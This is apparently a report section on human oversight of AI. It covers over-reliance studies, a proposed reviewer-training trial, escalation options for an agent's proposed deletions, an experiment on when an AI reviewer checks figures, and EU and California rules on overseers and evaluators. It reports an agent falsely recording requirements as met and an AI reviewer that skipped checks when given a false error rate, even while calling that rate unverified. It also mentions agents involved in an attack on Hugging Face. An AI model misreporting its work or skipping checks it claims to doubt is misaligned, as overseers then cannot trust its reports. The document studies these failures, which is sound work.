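Giving reviewers more to read can increase over-reliance on the AI, as its written reasoning did in *AI Knows Best?*. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of the web agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap is only suggestive. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable,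 and a flowchart emphasises the process.

The third study tested a polished version of the list, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each completed requirement. Participants who found an error did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

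Both this display and the court assistant break a task into requirements, so the format alone doesn't explain why one improved accuracy more clearly than the other. One likely reason is that the court assistant gave reviewers evidence they could check. It quoted the case file, and software confirmed that each quotation was there. The display's green ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent falsely recorded as met still got a tick. Such a tick gives the reviewer no new evidence, even though it looks like the result of a separate check.

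A tool can also hide the AI's answer and help only with parts of the question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, and by a statistically uncertain 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who worked on smaller subtasks without seeing the AI's answers showed fewer signs of over-reliance. But on the questions the AI got right, they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who saw its answers.

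### A trial that would isolate the effect of training

Researchers could measure how much training helps by recruiting reviewers with no AI training and randomly assigning them to one of two courses of the same length. One group would practise on AI outputs, some of them wrong, and learn after each verdict what they had missed. The other would study something unrelated to spotting errors. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, 2026) used a similar control in a study of chatbots that agree with their users too readily. Everyone watched an introductory video, then one group learned to question the chatbot's agreement and the other got general advice on writing prompts.

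After the courses, everyone would judge new cases, with correct advice on some, faulty advice on others and no advice on the rest. All three are necessary, because a course that taught people to distrust everything would look successful on the faulty cases alone. With invented results for two possible courses, the comparison might look like this:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Faulty advice | Overall, if 10% of advice is faulty |
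|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control course | 70% | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Course that teaches checking | 70% | 90% | 65% | 87.5% |
| Course that teaches distrust | 70% | 75% | 65% | 74% |

Both courses improve accuracy on faulty advice by 15 points, but the one that teaches distrust makes reviewers worse overall. Doctors may already ignore too much good advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

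The trial would need more people than the earlier ones. The 2025 trial, with 44 physicians, had a margin of error of about six points, and halving that would take about 176 physicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, comes close to the right design because one of its three groups got no information about the AI's accuracy. A warning reduced how much the students adopted the AI's bias. But a warning is much less instruction than a course, and the students were classifying tissue samples for an invented disease.

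Some of the faulty advice in the new trial should be mistakes that an AI made without being told to, because reviewers who practise on planted errors may learn to recognise only the kinds that researchers think to plant.

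## Who decides the cases that instructions do not settle

A well-trained reviewer may spot a problem that the instructions don't say how to handle. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent tidy its files, and an employee has to approve every deletion. The agent proposes deleting 4,000 customer complaints because company policy is to delete complaints after three years. The only exception is for records under a legal hold, an order from the company's lawyers to keep documents for a dispute, and nobody has issued one. But the reviewer remembers that a customer wrote last week threatening to sue over a heater that caught fire, and some of the old complaints are about the same heater.

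A court might object to the deletion even though the written rule permits it. In US federal courts, for example, a company can have a duty to preserve evidence as soon as it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Keeping everything isn't safe either, because European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The policy could mention threats of legal action, but then someone would have to decide whether an angry online review counts as a threat. Training, precedents and experienced reviewers would also leave some cases like this one unsettled.

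### Five ways to decide

The retailer could settle the question in five ways. The staff times are invented.

| Who or what decides | What happens to the complaints | Staff time | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | It depends on the reviewer | 10 minutes | The reviewer, at least in name |
| A senior adjudicator, here a company lawyer | The lawyer keeps the 150 about heaters and releases the rest | 40 minutes | The lawyer |
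| A panel of three | The majority decides | 3 hours | The panel as a group |
| A cautious default | All 4,000 stay for now | 1 minute | Whoever wrote the default |
| The author of the policy | The policy changes, for these complaints and later ones | 1 day | The author |

Leaving unsettled cases to the reviewer saves time and money, and works well when mistakes are easy to undo. But two reviewers may treat the same request differently, and the company may never find out, because a reviewer who settles a question alone has no reason to report it. If the complaints turn out to matter, the court will hold the company responsible. The company may then blame the reviewer, even though the reviewer had only ten minutes to decide and the policy allowed the deletion. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely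 controlled.

A lawyer knows things the reviewer doesn't, and can find an option between approving and rejecting an action. But escalation is hard to sustain at high volume. If the agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and reviewers escalate 1% of them, at 15 minutes each, the escalations take 25 hours of lawyers' time a day. Queues then form, and reviewers learn not to escalate. The lawyer also sees only what reviewers send. A reviewer who hadn't read last week's letter would have approved the deletion, and the lawyer would never have heard about it. An adjudicator should therefore also review a random sample of the cases that nobody escalated.

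A panel helps only if its members are usually right. If three people each have an 80% chance of being right, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the policy's wording misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time. Three records clerks could easily do worse than one lawyer. A panel is more useful if its members know different things and write down their verdicts before they talk. Panels also weaken responsibility, since each member can blame the other two, unless a chair signs the decision and gives reasons.

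A panel can also require unanimity, as the EU's AI Act does for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1%. In practice, reviewers look at the same images, so they will often make the same mistake. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

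A cautious default suits the complaints because the company can still delete them next month but can't recover them once they're gone. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a similar default in the AI Act. An organisation must suspend a high-risk system, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. Sometimes it is hard to tell which option is cautious. Freezing a suspicious payment protects the account holder, but not if they need the money for urgent surgery. Temporary holds also tend to become permanent because nobody gets into trouble for leaving one in place, so a default needs an expiry date and a named person who has to decide by then.

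Only the policy's author can change the rule, and the author may be the only one who knows what it was for. If the three-year limit was meant to save storage, 150 complaints take up too little to matter, but if it was meant to protect customers' privacy, the company needs a better reason to keep them. The main risk is that an author alarmed by one near miss overreacts and orders the company to keep every complaint forever. Asking the author is also slow, so the reviewer needs a way to handle the case in the meantime.

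For the complaints, a sensible arrangement would combine three of these: the default is to keep the files, the lawyer decides within two days, and the author gets a monthly list of the lawyer's decisions. Those decisions can serve as precedents until the policy changes. A chatbot's choice of greeting does not need this much process. A dispute about values, such as the one over the care home, should go to the author or a representative panel instead of a lawyer.

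### When closer checking pays

None of this helps if the reviewer approves the deletion without looking. Checking everything is expensive, however, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tests a simple rule for when it is worth the cost. In the example, a full check of a document takes 27 minutes, and an error that nobody catches costs 600 minutes to put right. If *q* is the share of documents that contain an error, skipping the check costs 600*q* minutes on average. A full check is therefore better than no check when:

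*q* > 27 / 600 = 4.5%

The formula assumes that a full check finds every error. If it finds only a share *s* of them, the threshold becomes 27 / (600 × *s*). At the 44% detection rate in *EduPanel*, the threshold would rise to about 10%. A check that misses more errors is worth less, so a company may gain more by making errors easier to find than by ordering more checks.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, responded to time penalties for looking up figures and for missing errors. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies. Another model had drafted the briefs from official filings, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions set a penalty of 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error.

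In 120 reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. When it was 2%, reviewers looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, just above the threshold, they checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more they always did. Across all the error rates, they checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews.

Checking part of a brief can take less time overall than either. In a separate test, Lijo limited the number of lookups and measured how many planted errors the reviewer caught, using 25 faulty briefs for each limit. The last three columns combine those catch rates with the experiment's time values to give the average minutes per brief, including the minutes counted for missed errors.

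| Lookups | Errors caught | Cost if 2% of briefs are wrong | Cost if 5% are wrong | Cost if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 32% | 11 | 23 | 44 |
| 3 | 48% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 9 | 100% | 27 | 27 | 27 |

One lookup is the best option when 5% of briefs are wrong, and a full check becomes the best only when about 6% are. The samples are small, so the exact figures may not hold, but a single well-chosen check can clearly be worth more than its share of the time. The reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as random picking would have.

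The rule also depends on knowing the error rate. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. With the correct rate, it let none through. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

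These results come from one AI model whose instructions stated the costs, and Lijo does not claim that people would behave the same way. The arithmetic applies to human reviewers too, but nobody has shown that they follow it. Reviewers get tired, and they rarely know the error rate or the cost of a mistake.

Those two numbers are hardest to estimate for hard cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, a company needs to audit about 67 outputs of the same kind and find no errors. It could do that for routine deletions, but an average across all deletions can hide a high error rate in the hard cases. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 980 are routine and 20 involve possible evidence. If 1% of the routine deletions and half of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is about 2%, and reviewers following the rule would skip all 1,000. Auditing the hard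 cases separately would take a long time because there are so few. The auditors would also need to know the right answer to each case, and these cases are hard because the right answer is difficult to determine.

The harm from a mistake is just as uncertain. The heater complaints may be worthless, or they may decide a lawsuit. If checking takes an hour and a wrong deletion is as bad as losing 10 hours, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. If a wrong deletion is as bad as losing 10,000 hours, the threshold drops to 0.01%. The formula gives no useful guidance to a company that can't tell which estimate is closer.

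Lijo models a worker who finds more errors the longer they search. When errors are common, a worker who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold loses nearly five times as much as one who underestimates it tenfold. This result comes from a simple model, but it supports treating an unfamiliar case as risky until someone has looked at it.

### What European law requires of overseers

The AI Act has rules for the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. The rules would usually not cover an agent that tidies a retailer's files. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

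In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore the output, and stop the system safely. According to the European Commission, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

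Neither article sets a number of training hours, a test, or a minimum time per case. What counts as necessary therefore depends on the system, and an inspector may find it hard to prove that an overseer fell short. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is particularly hard to enforce. It also objects that the Act puts this duty on providers, although the way a deployer organises the work can also cause the bias. An inspector can check that a screen displays a warning about over-reliance, but not whether the reviewer heeded it. Even the trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when they got faulty suggestions.

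IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that company teams often point to an organisation chart as evidence of competent oversight. The chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the skill and time to recognise a bad output. Better evidence would include how many known errors the overseer catches, how long they get for each case, and what happened the last few times they overruled the system.

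In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed when they apply:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed by use, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those that are, or protect the safety of, products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

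Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to some products if other safety laws protect people at least as well.

The same regulation softened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and applies to every provider and deployer, regardless of risk. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explains that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and was a burden on smaller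 ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* interprets the new version as a less strict obligation and predicts that its practical effect will depend on official guidance.

The change to Article 4 doesn't lower the standard in Article 26, which will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training. But that requirement doesn't start until December 2027, and until then the weaker literacy duty is the Act's main training requirement for people who review AI.

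Data protection law already has a stricter test for human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant, as when a bank refuses a loan. Under guidance that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a bank cannot avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the person involved must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

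In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. Britain put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into legislation in 2025.

The AI Act's oversight rules mostly concern what an overseer can do, while the GDPR test concerns what a person did in a particular decision. A bank could hire a qualified overseer, provide a stop button and still fail the GDPR test by allowing only 15 seconds per application. How often the overseer disagrees with the software isn't enough to show whether the bank passes, because someone who never overrules it may be careless or working with very accurate software. Adding a few applications with known errors would help distinguish between these explanations.

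### Who may evaluate AI in California

Competence is a harder question with outside evaluators, because the public has to rely on their verdicts and can rarely check them. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly turn to these evaluators, who audit AI systems for the companies that make them. California passed two laws about them in September 2026.

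The first creates a designation that evaluators can apply for. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency has to consider an applicant's technical expertise, independence from the companies it assesses, and management of conflicts of interest. A company may pay market rates for its own assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework.

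The second law is compulsory but has a narrower purpose. From January 2029, only people on a state register may sell or carry out certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a research group that tests whether a model can help hackers may not need to register. Registered auditors must meet independence standards and sign a statement that they followed the rules. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements.

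The economist Milton Friedman distinguished three ways to regulate a trade. Registration lists the people who practise it, certification confirms that some people meet a standard but lets others work too, and licensing allows only licence holders to work. SB 813 is closest to certification. AB 1405 is a form of registration, although it bans people who don't register from working. Neither law creates a full licence based on proven skill.

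Supporters compare AI audits to financial ones. Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, argued that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Customers can't easily judge an evaluator's work, so a poor evaluator can undercut a good one. Certification would help customers who want a good evaluator, but it would do less about a developer that deliberately picks a lenient one, because that developer already knows what it is buying. Licensing would deal with this more directly, if it actually excluded lenient evaluators.

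At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the draft "premature". It argued that AI auditing has no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors, and that a register without them would produce inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". This objection is reasonable, because evaluators of general-purpose AI have no agreed list of what to test, whereas accountants check a company's books against detailed rules. Friedman's objection to licensing would also apply, since established firms can use entry requirements to keep out competitors and raise prices. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that administering an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a small research group might not be able to afford.

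An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the agency draws on existing standards and consults working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and applicants propose their own tests and methods. This avoids fixing immature methods in law, but two designated organisations could use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

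Independence is also hard to define. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, and the model it used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Free access isn't a payment that depends on the result, so it might satisfy that part of SB 813. But the agency also has to consider whether an evaluator depends operationally on the company it assesses, and an evaluator that needs the company's help to continue its investigation arguably does. Public funding could reduce this dependence, though evaluators would still need access to the models.

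The Chamber's objection is stronger against a strict licence than against a voluntary designation, which the state can revise as methods improve. But a designation based mainly on qualifications and paperwork would repeat the mistake of offering an organisation chart as proof of oversight. The agency could also give applicants an AI system with faults it already knows about, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise. The agency has until January 2028 to decide whether to require such a test.
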